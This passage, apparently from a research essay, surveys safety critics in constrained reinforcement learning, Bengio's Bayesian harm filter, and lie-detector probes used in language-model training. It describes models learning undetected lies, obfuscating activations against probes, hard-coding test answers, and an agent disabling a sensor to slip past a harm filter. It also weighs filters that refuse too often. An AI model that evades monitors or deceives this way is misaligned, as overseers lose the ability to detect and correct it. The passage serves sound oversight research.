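Suppose the limit d is 10, and all the actions that earn a good reward have a true cost of 12. The critic's estimates for them range from 9 to 15. At first the policy chooses evenly among them, so the average estimate is 12 and λ rises. Training then shifts the policy towards the actions with the lowest estimates. Once the average estimate drops below 10, λ falls and training puts more weight on reward again. The policy now meets the limit according to the critic's estimates, but its true cost is still 12.

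Even a constant error matters here, because the method compares the estimate with a fixed limit. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a reward estimate can be far off and still be useful if it ranks actions correctly, while even a small error in the cost estimate can push λ in the wrong direction.

Bootstrapping, which means training the critic on its own later predictions, spreads the error. The training target is the cost of the next step plus the critic's estimate for the action the policy would take after that, rather than the full observed future cost. If the policy favours actions with low estimates, the critic's underestimates become part of the target for the step before.

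For example, suppose the agent has two equally good actions at each step, each action costs 5, and each estimate is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. Because of the optimiser's curse, the lower estimate is 1 too low on average. The target for the previous step is therefore already 1 too low, and choosing the lower of two noisy estimates there takes off another 1. Over ten steps the true cost is 50, but the critic predicts 40 on average, so the policy would appear to comply with a limit of 45.

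The errors tend to be larger in off-policy learning, where the critic learns from stored experience that earlier versions of the policy collected. Off-policy learning needs far fewer trials than on-policy learning, which uses only experience from the current policy. But the stored experience may contain few examples of the actions the policy is moving towards.

Wu, Tang and colleagues measured the cost critic's error in SAC-Lag, a standard off-policy algorithm with a penalty weight. During training on two simulated tasks, they repeatedly ran the current policy for 100 test episodes and compared its average cost with the critic's estimate. The critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policy did poorly at staying within its cost limit.

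### Adding a margin for disagreement

One fix is to train several critics on the same data from different initial weights. The cost estimate is the average of their predictions plus k times their standard deviation. The invented example below uses five critics and k = 0.5.

| Action | Predicted costs | Average | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 11, 11, 11, 11, 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Unfamiliar | 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 | 10 | 11.4 |

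Switching from the plain average to the cautious estimate reverses the ranking, so the familiar action now looks safer than the unfamiliar one. But if the unfamiliar action's true risk is 12, its cautious estimate is still too low. Raising k to 2 increases that estimate to 15.7, which is high enough but might rule out an action the policy needs.

Wu, Tang and colleagues also make the penalty respond immediately to the estimated cost. They replace λ in the policy's update with

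the larger of 0 and λ + c × (estimated cost − d),

where c is a positive constant. With λ at 3 and c at 10, an estimate 0.2 above the limit raises the penalty weight to 5, and one 0.2 below lowers it to 1. This reduces the policy's swings across the limit. The agent then collects more of its experience near one policy, the critics come to agree there, and the safety margin shrinks.

In example runs of the combined method, CAL, the cost estimate started too high on one task and gradually approached the measured cost. On simulated robot tasks, CAL matched the reward of leading on-policy methods with far fewer trials, and none of the five on-policy methods in the comparison met the cost limit on every task. Giving rival off-policy methods more training updates per trial increased their reward but didn't improve their compliance with the limit, as one would expect if the extra optimisation acted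 on a cost estimate that was still too low.

Without a margin (k = 0), violations rose substantially, and on two tasks the policy never settled below its limit. Setting k too high reduced the reward the policy earned.

The margin gave less protection when costs were rare. In the PointButton2 task, where the agent seldom incurs a cost, the cautious estimate did not overestimate the cost early in training. Wu, Tang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning from sparse costs. If the training data contain no costs, as with a rare catastrophe, the critics may all predict zero, and then the margin is zero too.

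They also tried CAL on a real advertising platform, where the cost limit represented each advertiser's target return. In the fourth week, CAL's total payments were more than twice those of the next best method, and it missed 17.3% of the targets, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for the others. A developer would need a far lower miss rate if the limit were meant to prevent a serious harm.

### A critic trained to overestimate failure

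*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) builds caution into the critic's training. The critic estimates the probability of failure after each action. The agent receives a single signal when it fails, for example when a walking robot falls, and the episode then ends.

Its training loss has two parts. One rewards correct predictions in the usual way. The other, with weight α, raises the estimate for actions the current policy would take and lowers it for actions in the stored data. If an action makes up a share D of the stored actions in some situation and a share P of the policy's choices, and the critic can set each estimate freely, the loss is lowest at

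ordinary estimate + α × (P/D − 1).

The example below has two actions with a true failure probability of 5% and α = 0.05.

| Action | Share of stored data | Share of current choices | True probability of failure | Critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 90% | 60% | 5% | 3.3% |
| New | 10% | 40% | 5% | 20% |

Averaged over the policy's choices, the critic's estimate is 10%, twice the true failure probability. But the critic underestimates the old action's failure probability by a third, so a search for actions with low estimates can still select actions whose risk it underestimates.

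The agent carries out such a search whenever it acts. It draws up to 100 actions from the policy and looks for one whose estimated risk is below a threshold, though in practice it takes the one with the lowest estimate. The threshold is (1 − γ) × (χ − the failure rate in the last round), where χ is the permitted failure rate and γ, usually 0.99, sets how much later steps count. With χ at 3% and no failures in the last round, an action passes only if its estimate is at most 0.03%. If the last round's failure rate was 3% or more, no action with a positive estimate can pass, and the agent takes the one with the lowest estimate among the 100. This also happens in the first round, when the critic has learned least.

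If the 100 estimates had independent normal errors and the actions were equally dangerous, the lowest estimate would be about 2.5 standard deviations too low on average. Correlated errors would make the effect smaller.

### What the bound on failures requires

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the failure rate of each new policy is at most

χ + ζ + √(2δ) × γm/(1 − γ)² − Δ/(1 − γ).

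Here ζ is the sampling error in the old policy's measured failure rate, and δ is the largest permitted KL divergence between successive policies. The quantity m is the most that switching to the new policy for one action can change the probability of failure in any situation, averaged over the actions the new policy might choose. Δ is the critic's average overestimate of how much the new policy's actions raise that probability. For the failure rate to stay below χ, Δ has to be large enough to outweigh the sampling error and the change in policy.

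The experiments used a γ of 0.99 and a δ of 0.01. Ignoring sampling error, Δ would have to exceed 14m at these settings. Because m can't be calculated exactly before the update, the paper uses the safe value of 2, which puts the requirement at 28. But Δ is the difference between two changes in probability, each between −1 and 1, so it can't exceed 2, and the guarantee can hold only if m is below about 0.14. Reducing δ to one in a million would lower the worst-case requirement to 0.28, but training would have to take much smaller steps.

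The proof also assumes that the critic overestimates risk in a particular way, which a neural network may not have learned to do early in training. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails at that stage, because the critic is inaccurate and because the agent acts after drawing 100 actions even if none passes. Without that limit, an agent whose critic overestimated risk too much would keep drawing actions forever.

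Even under its assumptions, the method doesn't prevent all failures, because the critic needs examples of failures to learn from. If χ shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of training rounds, the total number of failures grows at most with the square root of the number of trials. A hundred times as many trials would then raise the upper limit on failures tenfold. That may be acceptable when a failure means that a simulated robot falls over, but not when it means a catastrophe that can happen only once.

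### Results in simulation and later methods

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested their method on five simulated tasks. A point agent and a car each had to cross mazes with traps, a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it in one task and without crossing a boundary in another, and a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. They compared the method with ordinary training, training with a penalty for failure, constrained policy optimisation, and a method whose safety estimate came from 20 critics.

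The conservative critic reduced the failure rate during training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better task reward. Two of the other methods also eventually reached a failure rate near zero, so much of the advantage came from becoming safe sooner. Stricter limits reduced failures but slowed task learning. Even with a limit of zero, the agents failed quite often at first, and the average failure rate fell below the limit only after about 500 episodes.

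Performance was nearly the same with α at 0.05, 0.5 and 5. If the overestimate were the main reason the method works, changing its weight a hundredfold should have had more effect. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the whole method works than that the theory correctly explains why.

Cost underestimation remains a problem in newer work. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) attributes most constraint violations during training to it, both in methods with a penalty weight and in those that enforce the limit directly. The paper's remedy, MICE, uses a memory to add an extra cost that steers the policy away from high-cost regions it has already visited. MICE has a convergence guarantee, but a memory of past costs can't help the agent avoid a kind of harm it has never encountered.

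*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) trains on a fixed dataset and requires the critic's average risk estimate for unsafe and unfamiliar actions to stay above a chosen floor. This rules out fewer familiar safe actions than raising all estimates would. However, because the floor applies to an average, the critic can still give a low estimate to an individual dangerous action.

### Taking the worst hypothesis that remains plausible

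*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different kind of cautious estimate. The method starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which gives the probability of every possible observation and the probability that a proposed action will cause harm. The estimate is the highest probability of harm under any hypothesis that is still plausible given the data, and a filter blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

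Each hypothesis starts with a prior probability. After the data are observed, its posterior probability is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability of the data under that hypothesis. The main assumption is that one hypothesis on the list is true and has a prior above zero.

The filter multiplies each hypothesis's posterior by the probability of harm under that hypothesis, and takes its risk estimate from the hypothesis with the largest product. If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the true hypothesis eventually has the highest posterior. Another hypothesis can then have the largest product only if it gives at least as high a probability of harm as the true one, so the estimate can't be too low. The theorem doesn't specify how much data this takes.

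An acting agent's observations usually depend on its earlier actions, so Bengio and colleagues prove a second result without assuming independence. They rank the hypotheses by posterior and keep each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and those ranked above it. If α is below δ times the prior of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ the truth stays on the shortlist forever. The highest probability of harm on the shortlist is then never below the true one. (Here α and δ are unrelated to the weight and divergence limit in the previous method.)

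For example, suppose a warehouse robot proposes to drive at full speed, and harm means hitting someone. The three hypotheses had equal priors, and the robot has since collected some data.

| Hypothesis | Posterior | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The floor is dry | 90% | 0.1% |
| The floor is damp | 9% | 5% |
| The brakes are faulty | 1% | 90% |

Averaging over the hypotheses gives a 1.4% probability of harm. The rule for independent data chooses the faulty-brakes hypothesis, which has the largest product, and returns 90%. The rule for dependent data gives a result that depends on α.

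| α | Hypotheses kept | Estimated harm | Guaranteed chance that the truth stays on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Dry floor | 0.1% | None |
| 0.05 | Dry floor, damp floor | 5% | About 85% |
| 0.005 | All three | 90% | About 98.5% |

A filter with a 10% threshold would block the drive only in the last case, and new evidence can reverse that decision. Suppose the robot makes a successful test stop, which had a probability of 99% on a dry floor, 95% on a damp one and 10% with faulty brakes. The posterior for faulty brakes falls to about 0.1%, so the hypothesis leaves the shortlist even with α at 0.005, and the filter allows the drive.

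As long as the true hypothesis is on the shortlist, the bound holds for every possible action at once. An agent can therefore search a million actions for the one with the lowest estimated risk without making the bound less reliable.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the filters on a bandit, a simple problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, in this case ten. Each option has ten features, each randomly on or off, and some features are worth one point. The agent sees each option's features but doesn't know which ones are valuable, so it starts with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses about which ones are. The reward is the number of valuable features that are on, plus random noise. If the reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, so seeking high rewards gives the agent a reason to choose dangerous options.

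The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 choices for each filter. One filter had access to the true hypothesis, for comparison. It almost eliminated explosions when the limit was strict enough, but still allowed many when the limit was 10% per choice. This is expected, because a 10% risk on each of 25 choices gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion. A limit that is safe for one action may therefore be far too high for a long task.

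The cautious filter rarely blocked anything when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent, but when α was close to 0 it blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. Intermediate values gave results similar to those of a filter that averaged over all the hypotheses, sometimes with more explosions and less reward.

Choosing α by how often the estimate is at least as high as the true risk would also be misleading. With a large α, the estimate was high enough more often than the theorem guaranteed, but only because of the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true risk of 50%, it was usually too low. To guarantee at least 95% reliability in this problem, α would have to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 1 in 20,000, which would make the filter extremely cautious.

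The agent in this experiment chose options by their expected reward and did not learn to get past the filter. The results therefore measure how well the filter balances safety and reward, but not how well it would work against an agent trained to get past it.

### What an agent trained to pass the filter could exploit

Since the theorem covers every action, an agent can reliably exploit the filter only where the theorem's assumptions fail. The most obvious gap is approximation, because a realistic system has too many hypotheses to check and would have to search for a plausible one that predicts harm. If the search misses the worst hypothesis, the estimate is too low, just as a weak attack on an image classifier underestimates the worst loss. In the warehouse example with α at 0.05, missing the damp-floor hypothesis would reduce the estimate from 5% to 0.1%.

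Training would favour actions on which the search fails. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to ensure that the agent "has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator". They suggest using neural networks to approximate the posterior, but acknowledge that these can be vulnerable to adversarial inputs. Finding the shortlist is also much harder than approximating the posterior alone. Bengio argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that more computation can bring these estimates closer to the true posteriors, so the filter could become safer as computing power grows. But the agent could also use more computation to search for the remaining errors.

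The bound can also fail if the true hypothesis isn't among those considered. Bengio and colleagues give an example with a fair coin and two hypotheses, one favouring heads and the other tails. If these give heads a probability of 60% and 40%, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. When heads are 12 ahead, the odds are about 130 to 1. The lead swings back and forth without limit, so the posterior probability of each wrong hypothesis in turn comes close to 1, infinitely often. A filter that relied on the posterior could therefore discard the more cautious hypothesis.

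Making the list longer reduces this danger, but the guarantee then requires more caution. With a billion equally likely hypotheses and 99% reliability, α must be below 1 in 100 billion, and any hypothesis with a posterior above α can block an action. Bengio and colleagues suggest that bounds needing only partial explanations of the world might avoid requiring one complete and correct hypothesis, but they haven't derived such bounds.

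The definition of harm may be incomplete too. Suppose one hypothesis is that a sensor records harm whenever it happens, and another predicts only what the sensor will record. While the sensor works, both make the same predictions, so the data can't distinguish them. With a small α, both stay on the shortlist until the sensor first fails. If the agent disables the sensor and then causes harm, the sensor records none, which counts as evidence for the second hypothesis. The filter can block the first act of tampering only if a hypothesis on the shortlist, such as the first, counts tampering itself as harm.

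The paper assumes that someone has specified harm and set up a way to collect data about it. It proposes treating ambiguity in a written safety rule as uncertainty about which of several formal interpretations is correct. The filter could then use the most cautious plausible interpretation, but it would still treat a harm as safe if every interpretation omitted it.

### LawZero's safety case

Bengio now works on these problems as scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal. Its main project is Scientist AI, a system meant to predict events without having goals. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares it to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without behaving like one.

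LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announces a formal safety case for the predictor. Training is meant to teach the predictor to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it can learn from human text without adopting the goals expressed in it. Training also never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. According to the announcement, a dangerous predictor would have to coordinate its dishonesty across many separate answers, and under the stated conditions training is extremely unlikely to produce one.

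This argument addresses the possibility that the filter has hidden goals and deliberately approves harmful actions. LawZero says the argument doesn't cover human misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or larger agentic systems built on the predictor. The exclusion of honest mistakes matters if a developer trains an agent to pass the filter, because training can make the agent more likely to propose any harmful plans that the filter wrongly approves.

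The safety case depends on assumptions that LawZero proposes to test in experiments. LawZero also says there is no trade-off between the predictor's accuracy and its safety. Even if this is true, a developer who uses the predictor to block actions must still decide how much risk to accept when the evidence is incomplete.

### The price of caution

Even a low rate of mistaken refusals adds up over a long task. If a filter has an independent 10% chance of blocking each safe action, an agent has only a 7% chance of completing 25 safe steps without a refusal. Reducing the rate to 1% raises that chance to 78%. The agent may be able to choose another action after a refusal, but a developer whose agent keeps stopping has a strong incentive to loosen the filter.

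More data doesn't always correct excessive caution. An agent tends to try actions whose risk the critic underestimates, and so learns their real risk, but it avoids actions whose risk is overestimated and never collects the evidence that would lower the estimate. The bandit has the same problem at the start of an episode. With a very small α, all 1,024 hypotheses are plausible, and for each option one of them gives value to every feature that is on. If the resulting estimates are all above the limit, the filter blocks every option and the episode ends before the agent has learned anything.

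Excessive caution is easier to correct when evidence about which actions are safe comes from outside the agent's own exploration. When Bharadhwaj and colleagues gave the car agent 1,000 stored examples marked safe or unsafe before training, it failed much less often. Bengio and colleagues suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless actions, because some simple hypotheses may still classify safe actions as harmful however much ordinary data the agent collects.

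*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) notes that earlier off-policy methods lacked a principled way to explore within a cost limit while learning conservative cost estimates. Exploration is even harder when the cost is a catastrophe, because the agent can't safely try an action to find out whether the estimate is too high.

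## Language models trained with a lie-detector penalty

A safety critic learns to predict harm by watching what an agent does. With a language model, a developer can also look for signs of harm in the model's internal activity. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. A simple lie-detecting probe takes the activations h for one answer and returns

s = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b)),

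an estimate of the probability that the answer is deceptive. The developer chooses the weights w and the constant b to fit answers already known to be truthful or deceptive. Training that penalises a high s resembles ARC's plan more closely than the earlier cases do, because the estimate comes from inside the model.

A model can score low either by not lying or by telling only lies that the probe misses. The penalty doesn't distinguish between the two, so which one training produces depends on how many lies the probe misses, how easily training finds them, and what else the model gains by lying.

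### A reward for lies the detector misses

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a test in which undetected lies receive the highest reward. Their dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident and the deceptive one denies it. An answer counts as deceptive only if the background facts directly contradict it.

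Cundy and Gleave fitted a probe to 5% of the data, using the model's middle layer at the end of each answer, and then used the probe to label the rest. They imagined cheap labellers, who prefer lies they don't notice, and expensive labellers, who review whatever the probe flags and prefer the truth. They simulated both groups' preferences with fixed rewards of 2 for a lie the probe missed, 1 for a truthful answer and −1 for a lie it flagged. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these rewards imply that a missed lie is preferred to a truthful answer 73% of the time and a flagged lie is preferred 12% of the time, though Cundy and Gleave give the second figure as 5%.

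If the probe catches a fraction t of the lies (its true positive rate), a lie like those in the dataset receives an average reward of 2 − 3t. This exceeds the reward for telling the truth only if t is below one third. If t is higher, the model has a reason to lie only if it can produce lies that the probe misses more often than it misses those in the dataset.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these labels in two ways. DPO learns from the fixed pairs of answers and needs no separate reward model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, first trains a reward model on the labels. The language model then writes eight answers to each question and learns from how their rewards compare. The table gives results for three trained models, each tested on 100 questions, and for the original model.

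| Training | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Deceptive answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With a detector that catches 57% of lies, the dataset's lies receive an average reward of 0.29 and the truth receives 1, yet the GRPO model lied almost every time. It had learned to tell lies that the detector missed, nearly all of which scored below the threshold used in labelling. Many still scored well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold could have caught them, though with more false alarms.

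GRPO models switched abruptly between the two outcomes, lying in over 85% of answers once the detector's true positive rate fell far enough. The paper puts the turning point at about 60% in one place and about 75% in another. DPO models lied gradually more as the detector got worse, but in less than 25% of answers at realistic detection rates. Cundy and Gleave think this is because DPO trains the model on one lie and one truth per question instead of having it generate its own answers during training. This makes it hard for the model to learn what separates a missed lie from a caught one.

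The low rates in the table are less certain than the high ones. GPT-4o judged the answers and agreed with human labels 91% of the time. If it wrongly marked one truthful answer in 12 as deceptive, a perfectly honest model would also have scored 8%.

### The KL penalty

GRPO subtracts β times the KL divergence from the starting model, which in this experiment was a version of Llama first trained to imitate the preferred answers. The policy that maximises reward minus this penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

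starting probability × e^(reward / β).

Suppose that, before training, a model tells the truth 999 times in 1,000 and tells a lie that the detector misses the other time. The lie's reward is 1 higher than the truth's, so ideal training multiplies the odds of the lie by e^(1/β).

| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of missed lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% |
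| 0.1 | 22,000 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 490 million | Over 99.99% |

Halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 turns a mostly honest model into one that nearly always lies. A better detector reduces lying because it makes missed lies rarer at the start. If the probability of a missed lie started at one in a million, a β of 0.1 would raise it to only about 2%.

When the detector caught about 70% of lies, about 90% of answers were undetected lies if β, the weight of the KL penalty, was below 0.05. Deception fell towards zero as β rose. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, β made much less difference, and DPO models stayed below 10% deception at every β tested. Cundy and Gleave doubt that developers of the largest models could rely on a strong KL penalty, because training for reasoning models tends to use ever lower values of β.

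### When missed lies are too rare to learn from

A good detector also helps because it leaves few missed lies in the reward model's training data. If the data contain 60,000 lies, a detector that catches 70% leaves 18,000 that get the highest reward, and one that catches 99% leaves 600. With so few examples, the reward model can't learn what missed lies have in common, and it tends to give all lies low scores.

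Part of the honesty therefore arises because the reward model copies the detector inaccurately. To test this, Cundy and Gleave trained a second reward model on the exact reward of each answer instead of on which answer won. It learned to distinguish caught lies from missed ones more efficiently, and the detector then had to catch about 75% of lies before training produced honest models, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model. More data might have a similar effect. With ten times as many lies, a detector that catches 99% of them would miss 6,000, as many as a 90% detector misses in the original data, though they would be a smaller share of the total.

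Larger models learn from fewer examples, so they might find the detector's gaps more easily. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models from 0.6 billion to 32 billion. Models of different sizes change by different amounts under the same β, so the researchers adjusted β during training to keep the KL divergence near 0.15.

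With a detector that caught 99% of lies in labelling, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. This decline with model size was robust for detectors that caught at least 80% of lies, and weaker below that. The 14% figure isn't directly comparable with the detector's 1% miss rate, because Hollinsworth and colleagues counted undetected lies with one fixed, stricter threshold. That threshold caught only about 80% of lies in the 2025 study, so the detector used in labelling would probably have flagged some of the lies they counted.

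The improvement with size is partly due to how honest the models were before reinforcement learning. Larger language models lied less at that point, and the limit on KL divergence kept them close to it. Honesty improved with size even though, with detectors that caught 80% of lies or fewer, larger reward models were more likely to score a missed lie above an honest answer. In 12 of 14 sets of experiments, Hollinsworth and colleagues couldn't distinguish the size of the starting model's effect from that of the reward model's preference for missed lies.

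### False alarms and unfamiliar data

A developer can raise the true positive rate of any detector by lowering its threshold, but the detector then flags honest answers more often. Cundy and Gleave's probe caught about 68% of lies when it flagged one honest answer in 1,000, and about 91% when it flagged one in 100. To catch more than 99%, it had to flag over 10% of honest answers.

The trade-off gets worse when the probe is fitted to different data. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that, at a true positive rate of 90%, a probe fitted to DolusChat flagged 0.3% of honest Llama answers and 1.9% of honest Qwen answers. Probes fitted to other collections of true and false statements flagged 3.7% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. A probe fitted to text from other models also did badly on the trained model's own writing. At high true positive rates, it flagged more than half of the truthful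 answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

When an expensive labeller reviews every flagged answer, false alarms only cost money. In a cheaper variant, the developer skips the review and gives every flagged answer a reward of −1. If unflagged honest answers earn 1 and the detector flags a fraction f of honest answers, honest answers earn 1 − 2f on average, which is negative once f exceeds one half. The model can raise its reward by making its honest answers score lower on the detector, so the detector's mistakes influence training even if the model never lies.

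The evidence on how much harm this does is mixed. In Cundy and Gleave's preliminary runs, deception rose again when the detector caught more than 90% of lies and false alarms became common, though one unusually deceptive model may account for much of the rise. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the cheaper variant did about as well as the full one, even in a test where the false alarm rate reached roughly 50%.

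### Penalties with and without a gradient

In both studies the probe affected only the labels. A developer could instead subtract its score directly during training. Let r(y) be the ordinary reward for an answer y, h(y) the trained model's activations for it, and α the weight of the penalty. Training then tries to raise the average of

r(y) − α × s(h(y)).

A small change in the model's weights can raise this average in two ways. It can change how often the model gives each answer, or it can change the activations that go with an answer and so change the score of the same text. The gradient has a part for each:

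average of [r(y) − α × s(h(y))] × ∇ln(probability of y) − α × average of ∇s(h(y)).

Reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO treat the detector's score as a fixed number attached to each answer, so the penalty directly changes only how likely each answer is. If a truthful answer scores 0.1 and a lie scores 0.9, the penalty makes the truthful answer more likely, but it does not directly train the model to lower the lie's score to 0.3 while the words stay the same. A differentiable penalty does, because it passes gradients through the probe.

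*The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), by Taufeeque and colleagues, examined the first kind of penalty in a coding environment. The model could earn reward by solving a programming problem or by hard-coding the answers the tests expected, and a deception probe's score counted against that reward. The study sorted the trained models into those that stayed honest, those that deceived but avoided triggering the probe through changes in their activations, and those that did so through changes in what they wrote. Training produced honest models when the KL penalty and the weight on the probe's score were both high enough.

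Taufeeque and colleagues also trained models without the probe penalty. These models' activations drifted too, and the probe became less reliable on them. The drift was therefore a side effect of reinforcement learning. The penalty itself rewarded only changes in what the model wrote, as the missing part of the gradient would suggest. This comparison is needed to tell whether Goodhart's law is at work. Suppose a probe catches 95% of lies before training, 60% after training with the penalty and 62% after training without it. A developer who saw only the first two figures would blame the penalty for the whole 35-point fall, when it may have caused only two points of it.

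One way to keep this drift from affecting the score is to read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model. The copy processes the trained model's answer, so the score depends only on the text. Cundy and Gleave scored answers this way, and Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used the same arrangement in reinforcement learning to reduce false claims by Gemma-3-12B. Their probes gave a higher reward when the model properly retracted or corrected a claim that another probe had flagged. The finished system made 58% fewer false claims, but only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer of them before any revision. The rest depended on running the probes alongside the model, so that it could revise flagged claims, and on choosing the best of 32 revisions.

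### Training through the probe

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried both approaches on a model with 1 billion parameters, using toxic language instead of lies. In the first, a probe picked the least and most toxic of five answers, and DPO learned from the pair. The share of toxic answers fell from 23% to 14%. In the second, they trained the model to imitate toxic online comments and minimised

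ordinary training loss + λ × (probe's estimate of toxicity),

with gradients flowing through a frozen probe. Without the penalty, this training raised toxicity from 22% to 38%, and with it to 35%.

The second result is expected from the gradient. The model was learning to reproduce fixed text, so training could directly lower the penalty only by changing the model's activations on that text, while the ordinary loss kept rewarding the model for reproducing it. The experiment is too small to support further conclusions. Each setting had one training run and 100 test prompts, so the difference between 38% and 35% could easily be chance. The two approaches also used different training tasks.

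A larger experiment had better results with a differentiable penalty. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, on prompts that instructed it to deceive. The model wrote answers, probes scored the activations at each word or piece of a word, and training followed the gradient of

max(0, 1 + z),

where z is the probe's raw score, positive for dishonesty. The loss reaches zero at z = −1, so the model gains nothing by pushing the score to an extreme. A second term penalised changes on ordinary prompts.

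After each change to the model, the procedure ran the same labelled examples through it and adjusted the probes to separate the honest text from the dishonest. The researchers then tested the model on 100 prompts from MASK, which pressures a model to contradict its stated beliefs. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, and to 0.75 with several linear probes, any one of which could flag dishonesty. The model's general ability stayed about the same, and its answers remained coherent.

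The researchers picked the best version of each model using the same 100 prompts, so the optimiser's curse probably inflates these scores somewhat. But sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain a gain of 28 points. The gain also shows that a gradient through the probe can change the model's behaviour. The activations that the probe reads also help determine the next words, so a change that lowers the probe's score can change what the model writes.

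Updating the probes seems to have been essential. In the same paper's experiments on harmful requests, the training loss fell to zero with frozen probes, but the average harmfulness of the answers stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Harmfulness fell much further with updated probes.

Researchers disagree about how much protection a developer gains by not passing gradients through the probe. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, is less worried about penalties applied this way, but in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* he treats the size of the difference as an open question. One reader of the essay guessed that reinforcement learning might do more damage in the end, because a gradient through one probe is likely to defeat only that probe, while a change learned from rewards could affect many. None of these experiments compares the two kinds of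 penalty with the same probe, task and amount of training, so they don't settle the question.

ARC's plan requires the gradient of the risk estimate q, so training would be directly affected by every way q depends on the network's internal structure, including ways unrelated to the true risk. The honest GRPO models are weak evidence that the plan would work, because the detector affected their training only through noisy labels and a reward model, both of which masked some of its mistakes. The updated probes are closer to ARC's plan, in which the estimator would also change with the model. But they stayed accurate because they were refitted after every step to labelled examples of dishonesty, and ARC's estimator would have no such examples.

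### Common lies with known answers

Every DolusChat conversation contains the information needed to recognise a lie, so another model could detect the lie by reading the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues expect this to work better than a probe. A probe would be more useful when only the model being tested has that information, but researchers would then find it harder to label the training data and check the result.

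The experiments also induced the deception. The labels rewarded undetected lies, every comparison paired a lie with a truthful response, and the prompts told Qwen3-14B to deceive. A model that learned to lie without these incentives or instructions might represent its lies differently. Most of the evidence comes from models with at most 70 billion parameters, and the scaling study's result for the 405-billion-parameter model comes from a single training run.

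These experiments also measured lies that were common enough to count, unlike the rare failures that ARC wants to estimate.

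## Using an estimate for training or keeping it for testing

A developer with a risk estimator or a lie detector can train models on its output, or keep it out of training and use it only to accept or reject finished models. Matt MacDermott (2025) argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* that the two uses have very different results, even though both favour models with good scores.

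MacDermott imagines a developer with a list of training methods, each with a 10% chance of producing an aligned model, meaning one that pursues the goals its developer intended. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones would pass. If the developer throws away each model that fails and tries another method until a model passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned.

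The developer could instead add a penalty for failing the test to the training loss. MacDermott assumes that every misaligned model that fails the test has nearly the same weights as a misaligned model that passes. Training would then probably make the small change needed to pass and leave the model misaligned, so the chance of an aligned model would stay near 10%. The 50% follows from the set-up by Bayes' rule, but the 10% is MacDermott's guess about how gradient training would behave.

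His analogy is a donor who wants to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. If she asks strangers to translate a sentence and pays the first who can, she will probably find a French speaker. If she first advertises the sentence and the prize on a poster, someone who doesn't speak French can look up the translation before she asks.

### How much training has to fix

MacDermott's guess implies that training on the test fixes almost nothing. In a different example, suppose 100 training runs produce 50 misaligned models, and the test flags 40 of those and no aligned ones. Discarding the flagged models leaves 60, of which 10 (17%) are misaligned. Training on the test would be the better choice only if it left a smaller share of models misaligned.

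The developer could instead train the 40 flagged models until they pass. All 100 models are then available, and the share that is misaligned depends on how many of the 40 the training really fixed.

| Share of flagged models truly fixed | Misaligned share of the 100 models |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 83% | 17% |
| 95% | 12% |
| 100% | 10% |

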